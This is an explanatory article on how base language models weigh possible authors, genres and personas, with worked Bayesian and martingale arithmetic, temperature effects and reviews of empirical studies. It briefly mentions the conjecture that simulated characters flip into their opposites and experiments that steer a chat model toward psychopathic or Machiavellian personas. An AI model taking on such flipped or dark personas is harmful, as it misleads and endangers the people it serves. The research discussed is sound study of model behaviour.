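# How a language model guesses who is writing, and how sampling settles the guess

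## What does it mean for a prompt to have many possible authors?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a text. Developers train it on a vast collection of documents, mostly written by people, such as novels, news articles, forum threads, product pages and film scripts. At each point in a document, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. Few people use base models directly, because companies train them further before selling them as chat assistants. The further training adds a default character, which a base model lacks.

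A prompt, the text that a user gives a model to continue, rarely identifies its author. A dozen words about a kettle could come from a customer, a copywriter or a comedian, and each would continue differently. A base model has to make one set of predictions that covers all these cases.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model predicts tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emoji. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. Its output is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, one for every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, "mat" would get a large share of the probability, and other things that cats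 sit on would divide much of the rest.

To get text from that list, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this is called sampling. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to quite different texts. A base model treats each added token just like the words the user typed, so the next prediction depends on both.

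The prompt "I have used this every day for a month, and I can say that" could begin several kinds of text. A sincere product review might continue "it boils fast, but the lid has started to stick". An advertisement might continue "my back pain is gone. Try it free for thirty days." A parody would keep the earnest tone but say something absurd, perhaps "my houseplants are now afraid of me". Here, a source is anything that could have produced the text, whether an author, a genre, a kind of document or a speaking character.

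Since all of these sources open documents in this way, the best prediction spreads its probability over their continuations, roughly in proportion to how often each source produces such an opening. Some next tokens barely distinguish between the sources, such as "It", which would suit the review, the advertisement and the parody, but "Try" at the start of the next sentence points strongly to the advertisement. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) say that GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, predicts the ways any person could continue a prompt, not how one particular person would. If the prompt is ambiguous, two samples may therefore contradict each other, as if different people had written them.

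### Why prediction calls for a guess about the source

A model predicts text better when it considers who is writing than when it relies only on overall word frequencies, because the parts of a document tend to be consistent. A reviewer who complains in the first line, for example, seldom raves in the third. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) shows what follows from this using a miniature world in which a committee writes an encyclopedia. A third of its members believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes, and no article names its author.

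Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles sampled from the trained network, 31% fitted an A-believer, 33% fitted a B-believer, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything, which is close to the equal thirds of the committee. A network that had learned only the overall frequencies of the encyclopedia, which is incoherent as a whole, would have mixed A and B freely in every article. A linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token in 98% of new articles, although the training data never mentioned types. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-articles, the network produced A-propositions 89% of the time.

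Andreas concedes that real writers do not recite lists of facts, so the encyclopedia example shows only that training to predict text can be enough to produce a guess about the author. An older experiment that Andreas recounts is closer to the kettle example. Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and that unit alone could separate favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92% accuracy. Forcing the unit to one extreme or the other made the network write praise or complaints. The network was not trained to identify the reviewer's attitude, but the attitude helps to predict the next word.

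Large base models can sometimes name the author of a text. The Understanding AI article reports a test in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, received 143 words from a piece by the journalist Timothy B. Lee that was too new to be in its training data. The model identified Lee, but it did poorly when it tried to continue in his style. This is one trial with one journalist, but it suggests that recognising an author and imitating one are separate abilities.

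Sampling also reverses the usual order of writing, in which a person has beliefs first and then puts them into words. Andreas imagines a model that has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to draw "sentient". Nothing before that token pointed to an author with odd views about rutabagas, but a plausible continuation now has to fit someone who holds such views and probably others like them. The sampled text starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs and develops that commitment token by token. Bayes' rule determines the size of each step.

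### Author, document, character

"Who is writing?" covers the real-world author, the kind of document, and the character who speaks in it. The review prompt leaves all three open, and one can change without the others changing, as the following cases show.

| Case | Real-world author | Kind of document | Who "I" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere review | A customer | Review | The customer |
| Paid fake review | A copywriter | Review, to all appearances | An invented customer |
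| Advertisement | A copywriter | Advertisement | An invented customer |
| Parody | A comedian | Parody | An invented and ridiculous customer |

A reader of the fake review may be quite sure what kind of document it is and what personality the speaker has, and still be wrong about the author. The words "Try it free" show that a text is an advertisement, but any of a thousand copywriters could have written it.

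Uncertainty about the kind of document causes the most familiar problem with base models. Understanding AI explains that a base model given "What's the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common on the internet. If labels mark the question as a user's and the next line as an assistant's, the text becomes a dialogue and the model answers. Reynolds and McDonell met the same problem when they asked GPT-3 to translate French. Instead of translating, the model often added another French sentence, as though continuing the passage, or printed blanks, as though the text were a worksheet for a student to fill in.

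Reynolds and McDonell proposed writing prompts that only the intended kind of document could contain. On the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tested, the prompt format from OpenAI's paper scored 18.7 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. A bare layout of language names and colons scored 33.3. Adding one worked example to that layout lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story. Reynolds and McDonell tested only one translation task, and they did not measure how much of the gain came from avoiding the wrong kind of document and how much from better translation.

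A model's internal activity also provides some evidence that it registers the kind of document it is processing. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify a prompt's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B, the numbers this network computes as it processes a text. Their best F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect, was 98% on one dataset and 71% on the other, in both cases above a control task. The activations therefore contain information about genre, but a classifier of this sort cannot show whether the model uses that information to predict the next token.

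Characters add another layer, because one author can voice several of them and stays the same when the speaker changes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example in *The Persona Selection Model* from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. In the model's continuation, David faces his dilemma and writes a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that to predict this, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes, what David wants, and the unnamed author who is telling the story.

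Such a voice is called a persona, meaning a consistent set of traits and manner of speaking that the model's text displays. A persona can affect the substance of a text as well as its tone. Andreas cites a test by Lin and colleagues that used questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With a neutral prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The figure was 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts contained any facts about the questions. Even with the professor prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong, so a well-chosen persona does not supply knowledge that the model lacks or fails to use.

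### Simulators, simulacra and superposition

The idea that a model's predictions cover many authors predates ChatGPT. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described language models as "multiverse generators", in which every possible next token opens a different continuation, each continuation branches again, and sampling follows one path through the tree. They built a writing tool on this principle that let users explore several branches of a story. Their paper on prompts, also from February 2021, called GPT-3 a "superposition of authors".

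The vocabulary that lasted came from "Simulators", an essay published online under the name janus. The blog Astral Codex Ten dates it to September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Until then, writers on AI risk had mostly imagined three designs: an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that GPT was none of these. Later that year, Andreas reached a similar view from academic language research, and wrote about the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author without using janus's terms. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds then set out the simulator picture for scientific readers in a paper published in *Nature* in November 2023. Marks and colleagues credit both Andreas and janus, and don't claim that the basic idea is original to them.

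In this vocabulary, the simulator is the base model together with the sampling loop. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is a character that appears in the text when the loop runs, much the same as a persona. Separating the two helps readers avoid attributing a character's goals to the network. David, in the story above, wants a job, but it does not follow that the network wants anything. Shanahan and colleagues go further and hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is some agency behind the character, at least in the assistants that companies make from base models.

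Superposition is the most misleading of the terms. Shanahan and colleagues define it as a distribution over all possible simulacra, and Shanahan's later essay *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) uses it in the same sense. This is ordinary uncertainty, like that about a tossed coin still under someone's hand. In physics, quantum states in superposition combine through amplitudes that can cancel each other out, which does not happen here. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, the 2023 essay behind the conjecture that characters tend to flip into their opposites, refers to the "amplitude" of each simulated process, but the quantity it describes is a probability that changes as the text grows.

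The term "collapse", also borrowed from physics, needs some care, because drawing a token removes all uncertainty about that token but usually only a little of the uncertainty about the source. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot told to think of an object need not have picked one. It gives answers that agree with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the questioner gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one, but if the questioner regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name another that fits just as well. A chatbot that first wrote its choice in a hidden note would behave like the person. The object stands for the character in a conversation. Shanahan and colleagues add that they are describing behaviour and take no position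 on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to a list of candidate characters.

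## How does one sampled token change the guess about the source?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In a base model, it applies in a loop. The weights of the possible sources determine the prediction for the next token, the sampling program draws a token from that prediction, and the token changes the weights. A few lines of algebra describe this loop if the model predicts exactly as a weighted average of sources would, which real models can only approximate.

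### From weights to predictions and back

Let h stand for the text so far, x for a possible next token and s for a source. The weight W(s | h) is the probability that s is producing the text, judging by h alone. P(x | s, h) is the probability that s would put x next. The model's own prediction is then

P(x | h) = Σₛ W(s | h) · P(x | s, h)

where Σₛ means adding up over all the sources. Statisticians call such a weighted average a mixture. If two sources have weights of 70% and 30%, and the word "kettle" has probability 0.1 under one and 0.5 under the other, the mixture gives "kettle" a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

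*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used a mixture to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. *PICLe* (2024), by Choi and Li, uses the same formula with personas as the sources, and *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses it with tasks.

Once the program has drawn x, each weight changes to

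W(s | hx) = W(s | h) · P(x | s, h) / P(x | h)

where hx is the text with x added at the end. In words, multiply each weight by the probability that its source gave to the token, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1 again. A source gains weight whenever it gave the token a higher probability than the mixture did. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* has the same rule in mind when it describes a prompt as updating the model in a "roughly-bayesian way".

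### The review prompt with numbers

In this example, the earlier prompt "I have used this every day for a month, and I can say that" leaves a 60% weight on a sincere review, 30% on an advertisement and 10% on a parody. The sampled text continues "it changed my life, and my toaster's". All the probabilities here are invented for illustration. The example treats each phrase as a single step, which gives the same result as updating for each token in turn, because a phrase's probability under a source is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

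| | Sincere review | Advertisement | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after the prompt | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability of "it changed my life" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weight × probability | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| New weight | 27.3% | 54.5% | 18.2% |
| Probability of "and my toaster's" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Weight × probability | 0.00027 | 0.00055 | 0.00909 |
| New weight | 2.8% | 5.5% | 91.7% |

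The products in the third row add up to 0.11, which is the probability that the mixture gave to "it changed my life". Dividing each product by 0.11 gives the new weights. The phrase is an advertising cliché, so the advertisement now has the largest weight. Three words about a toaster then move nearly all the weight to the parody, although the mixture gave them a probability of only about 1%. They were improbable under every source, but fifty times more probable under the parody than under the others. The new weights depend on this ratio, so a token that is equally improbable under all the sources doesn't change them.

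A guess with a weight of 91.7% can still be wrong. In about one such text in 36, the writer is a sincere reviewer with an odd turn of phrase, and the model will go on predicting jokes. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) derives this kind of mistake in a mixture of two sources. Even an ideal predictor with unlimited capacity becomes overconfident when the text so far happens to fit the wrong source. Better training would not remove the mistake, because the text is misleading.

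### Adding up the evidence

Comparing two sources at a time makes the arithmetic simpler. Dividing the update rule for source a by the same rule for source b cancels P(x | h), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log [W(a | hx) / W(b | hx)] = log [W(a | h) / W(b | h)] + log [P(x | a, h) / P(x | b, h)]

The ratio of two weights is the odds, so this is the log-odds form. Each token adds a number to a running total, positive if it favours a and negative if it favours b. With base-2 logarithms, the total is in bits, and adding one bit doubles the odds.

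In the example, the odds of parody against review start at 1 to 6, or −2.6 bits. "It changed my life" is four times as probable in a parody as in a review, which adds 2 bits. The toaster adds another 5.6 bits, bringing the total to about 5.1 bits, or odds of 33 to 1 for the parody. "It changed my life" doesn't change the odds between the parody and the advertisement, since its probability is 0.20 in both. The parody's probability rose from 10% to 18% only because the review's fell.

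If b would never write the token, b's weight drops to zero and stays there, because later updates only multiply it. The claim that characters who flip stay flipped depends partly on how close real characters come to this case.

Choi and Li used this sum to choose example statements for a prompt, so that a model would answer yes-or-no questions as a given persona would. They scored each candidate statement by its log-probability under a copy of the model trained on that persona, minus its log-probability under the original model, each summed over the statement's tokens. If the copy represents the persona well, this score is the logarithm of the factor by which the statement multiplies the persona's weight. With the three highest-scoring statements in the prompt, the chat version of Llama 2 gave answers that matched the persona 88.1% of the time, averaged over 99 personas, compared with 79.7%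 for three random statements and 65.5% for none. Choosing statements by similarity did nearly as well, at 84.6%, so the result supports the log-odds sum as a useful guide but doesn't show that the network computes it.

### One author at the start, or an average at every token

A more obvious way to write from a mixture is to draw a single source at the start, in proportion to the weights, and let that source write the whole text. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) defines its mixtures this way. A base model instead averages over all the sources at every token, and the weights shift as the text grows. Both procedures produce every possible text with the same probability.

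With an author drawn at the start, the probability of a text is the sum, over sources, of the source's starting weight times the probability that it writes that text. For "it changed my life, and my toaster's" this is

0.6 × 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.20 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00109

Averaging at each step instead gives 0.11 for the opening phrase and 0.00991 for the toaster, and their product is again 0.00109. The two methods agree for texts of any length. With the updated weights, the mixture's prediction for each token equals the probability of the text including that token divided by the probability of the text before it. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except the probability of the whole text.

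In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues point out the same equivalence for a program that imitates an expert without knowing which task the expert faced. If the program draws a task and then acts as the expert would on it, each action has the same probability as if the program had drawn from the prediction averaged over tasks. Drawing the task first is often easier to compute.

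A reader therefore cannot tell from finished texts alone whether an author existed from the start. The only way to tell is to stop a text halfway and sample the rest again, as with the chatbot in the game of twenty questions.

### Why no source gains on average

If the program samples from the model's unaltered predictions, one token leaves the weight of the leading source exactly the same on average. The leading source has the most influence on the next token, so the token tends to suit that source and raise its weight. But such tokens are expected, so each one raises the weight only a little. A rarer token that suits a rival can lower it a lot, which offsets those gains.

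To see this, take the new weight of source s after each possible token, multiply it by the probability of drawing that token, and add up the results:

Σₓ P(x | h) · W(s | hx)

= Σₓ P(x | h) · W(s | h) · P(x | s, h) / P(x | h)

= W(s | h) · Σₓ P(x | s, h)

= W(s | h)

The second line substitutes the update rule, and the mixture's probability P(x | h) cancels. The last step holds because a source's probabilities for all possible next tokens add up to 1. The expected weight after the next token therefore equals the current weight, so the weight is a martingale.

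In the review example, 11% of samples continue with "it changed my life", and the review's weight falls from 60% to 27.3%. In the other 89%, the review's weight rises to 64.0%. The average weight is still 60% (0.11 × 27.3% + 0.89 × 64.0%).

This is consistent with the idea that evidence points towards the truth. If a sincere reviewer is typing, the review's expected weight after this step is 62.2%. If a copywriter or a comedian is typing, it is 56.7%. When a model samples its own text, nobody is typing, and its tokens come up as if a reviewer were typing in 60% of cases and someone else in 40%. Averaged over those cases, the expected weight stays at 60%.

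A single text nevertheless settles on a source. The martingale convergence theorem says that a martingale confined between two limits eventually settles to some value. For sources that can be told apart, that value is 0 or 1, since evidence for one over the others keeps accumulating. The review's probability still averages 60% over many texts, and an average of zeros and ones is the proportion of ones, so the guess settles on the review in 60% of sufficiently long texts. Out of 1,000 long samples from the prompt, about 600 would be reviews, 300 advertisements and 100 parodies. Similarly, a gambler who makes fair bets, starting with 60 of the 100 chips on the table and playing until one side has them all, wins 60% of the time.

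*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) applies the theorem to a model's predictions rather than to the weights used in this argument. If the sequence meets a suitable condition, the predictions also form a martingale and converge to a limit that varies between sampled sequences. The paper interprets that limit as the hidden parameter behind the sequence.

### When the result holds

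The proof assumes that the same source writes the whole text. If a ghostwriter can take over halfway through a review, "a customer, then a ghostwriter" must count as a separate source with its own starting weight. A single source can still change its tone. For example, a comedian who writes three earnest paragraphs before the joke is one source, whose predictions depend on the text so far.

The guess can settle on one source only if the sources write differently. If two copywriters have identical habits, each token is equally likely under both, so the ratio between their weights never changes. The guess may settle on advertising without settling on either copywriter. Even when sources differ, a short text may end before one of them has nearly all the weight, as many reviews do.

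Whether the model's updating also has to be exact depends partly on what counts as a source. Li and colleagues, who use mixtures to study the short stretches of text in which a feature gets decided, let the analyst choose the sources, which might be stories about cats and stories about dogs, or right and wrong answers. If a source means "all the texts this model would write that turn out to be about cats", its weight is the chance that the story will be about a cat. That chance is a martingale under the model's own sampling, however poor the model is. Exact updating is required when the sources are the writers in the training data, whose habits the model may have learned badly. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that good average predictions do not prove that a model follows Bayes' rule, and cites tests in which language models violated a martingale condition.

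Finally, the result holds only if the tokens come from the model's own predictions. A user who types the next sentence can shift the weights in any direction, with no guarantee about the average. The sampling program's settings can also make the result fail, and in everyday use they often do.

### What temperature changes

Most sampling programs have a setting called temperature, written τ. They raise each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

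P_τ(x | h) = P(x | h)^(1/τ) / Σᵧ P(y | h)^(1/τ)

where y runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. As *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities alone, lower temperatures shift probability towards the likeliest tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0 the program always takes the single most likely token. That last case is greedy decoding.

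Suppose two sources have weights of 60% and 40%, and each always opens with its own word. At temperature 1, the first source writes 60% of the texts. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36 and 0.16, so the first source's share rises to 0.36/0.52, or 69%. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split in an example, where the less likely opening keeps a probability of 0.308. The first source's share is 64% at temperature 0.7 and 100% under greedy decoding.

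Sampling at a temperature other than 1 distorts the guess throughout the text, at every token to which the sources give different probabilities. In the martingale proof, P(x | h) cancels because the program draws tokens with the same probabilities that appear in the update rule. At other temperatures, the program draws with P_τ(x | h) instead, and the cancellation fails. Suppose every token is either "very" or "quite", and the first source uses "very" 60% of the time while the second uses it 40% of the time. If the weights again start at 60% and 40%, one token drawn at temperature 0.5 raises the first source's expected weight only to 60.4%. But the next prediction uses the updated weights, and the program sharpens that prediction too, so the effect accumulates. The guess eventually settles on the first source in about 65% of texts.

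Repeated sharpening can also favour a source that was not the most likely at the start. Suppose the weights are 40% for a review, 36% for an advertisement and 24% for a parody, and each source always writes the same text. The review opens with "it boils fast". The advertisement and the parody both open with "it changed my life" and then differ.

| | Review | Advertisement | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|
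| Temperature 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Whole texts squared | 46% | 37% | 17% |

At the opening, the cliché "changed my life" has a 60% chance and "boils fast" has 40%, so sharpening makes the cliché more likely. Where the texts next differ, the advertisement has 60% of the remaining weight, so sharpening makes it more likely too. The review was the most likely single source, but sharpening makes it less likely because the other sources share an opening and their chances are combined there.

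Formulaic writing has a similar advantage. Suppose advertisements have 40% of the weight and always open with the same word, while reviews have 60% spread evenly over twenty other words. Each review opening then has a probability of only 3%, and at temperature 0.5 about 90% of the texts are advertisements. Lowering the temperature favors the most probable words, so it favors an author with a stock phrase over one with varied habits. If the program could draw an author first and lower the temperature only within that author's writing, 40% of the texts would still be advertisements. It cannot do this with an ordinary base model, which outputs only word probabilities averaged over the possible authors.

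The bottom row of the table comes from sharpening whole texts instead of single tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the result a power distribution and prove that lowering the temperature does not produce it. With a power α, where α = 1/τ, the chance of choosing a token under each method is proportional to

- power distribution: the sum, over all complete texts beginning with h and x, of P(text)^α
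- low temperature: the sum of P(text) over the same texts, all raised to the power α

Low temperature therefore scores a token by the total probability of everything that could follow it, even if no single continuation is likely. The power distribution favors a token that leads to at least one very likely text, so the review comes out ahead in the last row. This distribution still changes how often each source wins, so it breaks the martingale too. It is also hard to use because rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* reports that existing methods do not sample it accurately with realistic amounts of computing.

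In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) tested how decoding affects ambiguous text in two small, early models, although the ambiguity was grammatical rather than about who was writing. They gave GPT-2 and an older kind of network 20 sentence openings such as "The employees understood the contract", where "the contract" can be the object of "understood" or the start of a clause such as "the contract would be changed". They sampled 100 completions of each opening and counted how many took the clause reading. At temperature 1, 27% of GPT-2's completions and 19% of the other network's did. At 0.6, the figures fell to 23% and 14%.

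Nucleus sampling, another common setting, had a similar effect. It keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a chosen total probability. This can remove a source from a mixture altogether. If three sources with weights of 60%, 35% and 5% each open with a different word, a cut-off of 90% keeps the first two, and the third never appears. Aina and Linzen's strictest cut-off, 60%, reduced the clause reading to 22% for GPT-2 and 15% for the other network.

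These shifts go in the direction predicted mathematically, but GPT-2's shift is small. If a single choice between two words had decided the reading, a temperature of 0.6 would have cut 27% to about 16%. But each reading can begin with many words, and lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution over individual words, not over readings. The 27% is also an average over 20 openings. Some of them favoured the clause reading, and a lower temperature should make that reading more common for those openings.

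## Do real language models behave like a mixture of authors?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to complete such lists. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and colleagues explained this as a guess about the source. Short biographies tend to give a name and then a nationality, so the examples make the model give more weight to the possibility that the text consists of short biographies. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first explanation of this kind.

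### A test with known sources

A list of such examples is an odd document, because a real biography would go from Einstein's nationality to his occupation and not to Gandhi. The joins between examples can therefore count against the right source. Xie and colleagues proved that the right source wins anyway if each example supplies more evidence than the joins can cancel. For the right source s* and a rival s, the ratio of the probabilities they give to n examples is

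P(examples | s) / P(examples | s*) = exp(n · r)

where r is the average evidence per example on a log scale, and is negative if the examples favour s*. If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Longer examples help, since joins then make up less of the prompt.

The proof assumes a model that has learned its training text perfectly. To see how trained networks compare, Xie and colleagues made up five sources, each with its own statistical rules for ordering tokens, and generated 1,000 documents from them, about 10 million tokens in all. They trained small networks on these documents and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples from one source. With 64 examples and the smallest vocabulary, Transformers (the design behind current language models) predicted the right token 60% of the time with 4 layers, 81% with 12 and 85% with 16.

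Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples stopped helping when all the training documents came from a single source, or when the tokens in those documents followed one another at random. In-context learning also failed when the prompt came from a source missing from the training documents. The update rule predicts this last failure, because a source that starts with no weight cannot gain any.

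Other results fit the mixture account less well. An LSTM, an older kind of network, got 96% right, although it predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the 12-layer Transformer did. How well a network predicts text is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it infers the source. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, and GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. If the examples were independent, their order would not affect the total log-odds. Here the joins make neighbouring examples dependent on each other, so even an exact predictor might be somewhat sensitive to order, but such large changes suggest that the networks were only approximating one.

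### Coin flips and missing patients

Nobody can list the sources behind a commercial model's training text, so Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models data whose possible sources were obvious. In the simplest case, a model sees the results of 50 flips of a biased coin and continues the list. The possible sources are coins with different chances of heads.

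If one coin produced the whole list, the order of the flips carries no information. The chance of heads on the next flip should therefore equal the chance of heads many flips later, averaged over everything the model might write in between:

P(flip n+1 is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n+k is heads | first n flips)

Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. It is a stronger condition than the earlier result about weights. For any model, the chance that its story will turn out to be about a cat stays the same on average as it writes, but a model can give heads a 50% chance on the next flip and still drift towards writing heads 70% of the time.

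Such drift would matter to a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. The model's prediction for patient 51 would depend on whether it filled in that patient first or last, although the order of patients is arbitrary. Falck and colleagues call the effect an "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions change on average when the only new data is its own output.

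The models tested were Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. When the models added 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models left that range more often when they added 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were short texts recording the symptoms and diagnoses of invented patients.

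Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their evidence is strong against a mixture of coins but weaker against a mixture of authors. A document full of zeros and ones could come from a coin, but it could also come from a person making up a list, who tends to avoid long runs, or from a program that repeats a pattern. In those documents the order matters, so a model that gives some weight to such sources could fail the test even if it updated the weights perfectly.

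Falck and colleagues also point out that small lapses add up. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each flip would do so at least once in 22% of the 25-flip continuations and 63% of the 100-flip ones. The larger GPT-3, a base model, did better on coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest this may be because the later models were trained to follow instructions. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models to supply expert knowledge to statistical models, cites work on both sides of the dispute and tests the question separately for each task, which seems sensible given how much the results depend on the data.

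### Personas as accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied more directly how a model guesses who is speaking. They filled each prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant said whether it would make various statements, always answering as the same personality would. The five personalities they tested were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, would answer a new question as that personality would.

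If every exchange added the same amount of evidence, the log-odds of the persona would rise in a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues instead fitted a curve that flattens:

log [W(persona) / W(anything else)] = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of exchanges, b is the log-odds before any of them, γ is the evidence from the first one, and α sets how quickly the evidence from later ones shrinks. For example, suppose b is −6 bits, so the odds start at 1 to 64, and γ is 1 bit. The persona then reaches even odds after 6 exchanges if there is no discount (α = 0), and after 36 if α = 0.5.

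Even a predictor that follows Bayes' rule exactly could show a discount. "Anything else" is a mixture that includes characters who resemble the persona in most respects. As the exchanges accumulate, these near matches gain weight within "anything else", so each new exchange does less to separate the persona from the alternatives. The fitted curve cannot show whether the discount comes from this or from imperfect updating.

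The curve's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fit, averaged over the five personas. That figure alone is less impressive than it looks, because any quantity that climbs from near 0 to near 1 and levels off will roughly follow an S-shaped curve, and the formula's adjustable numbers let it fit that shape.

Activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations to push its output towards a trait, provides a harder test. According to Bigelow and colleagues, steering should act like a change in the persona's starting weight, adding a constant to b and sliding the whole curve sideways so that fewer exchanges produce the same behaviour. Llama's answers followed this pattern. The formula also predicted how many exchanges the persona would need to reach even odds at each steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97.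 If examples and steering worked in unrelated ways, there would be no reason to expect their effects to add up on the log-odds scale.

Of these tests, this one gives the best quantitative support for the mixture account, but it has limits. The models had already been through assistant training. Each test set one persona against everything else, whereas a real prompt may be consistent with dozens of characters. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual responses. The held-out data came from other steering strengths, not new personas. Bigelow and colleagues also built the exchanges from existing datasets of persona statements, so the experiment tests how a model responds to evidence in its prompt, not what happens when it samples the evidence itself.

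PICLe, Choi and Li's persona method, assumes the mixture, so its success is only indirect evidence for it. Its comparison of ways to choose example statements does bear on the update rule. The rule implies that the ratio of two likelihoods should matter more than likelihood alone, because a statement that everyone is likely to make is weak evidence of who is speaking. On Llama 2, choosing statements by the ratio beat choosing them at random, while choosing them by likelihood alone did worse than random, with 71.8% persona-matching answers. The ratio also helped on GPT-J, a base model, where it gave 67.0%, against 58.4% for random statements.

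### Twenty questions and other secrets

If a model only averages over possible authors, no particular author exists behind the text until the text narrows them down. Shanahan and colleagues apply this idea to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. They argue that the object was not fixed in advance, since a regenerated answer may name a different one. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turned the game into a web application for students. The paper compares the chatbot's game with the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version", in which there is no object at the start and the questions and answers gradually produce one.

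Shanahan and colleagues reasoned from how chatbots generate text and gave no counts. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported counts in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 chat and reasoning models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. An honest player who has picked a number says yes to that number only, so the ten frequencies of "yes" should add up to 1, even if the player picks some numbers more often than others.

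For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less. DeepSeek-V3 said no to every number from 1 to 10. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.09, but apparently by luck. Its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models said no because any single guess is probably wrong.

They take the totals as evidence that the models had no number in mind. The totals also count against the mixture account, at least in its simplest form. Suppose a model had no number in mind but averaged correctly over honest players who had each picked one. It would say yes to each number as often as those players pick it, so the total would still be 1. A model that denies all ten numbers is therefore not averaging over honest players.

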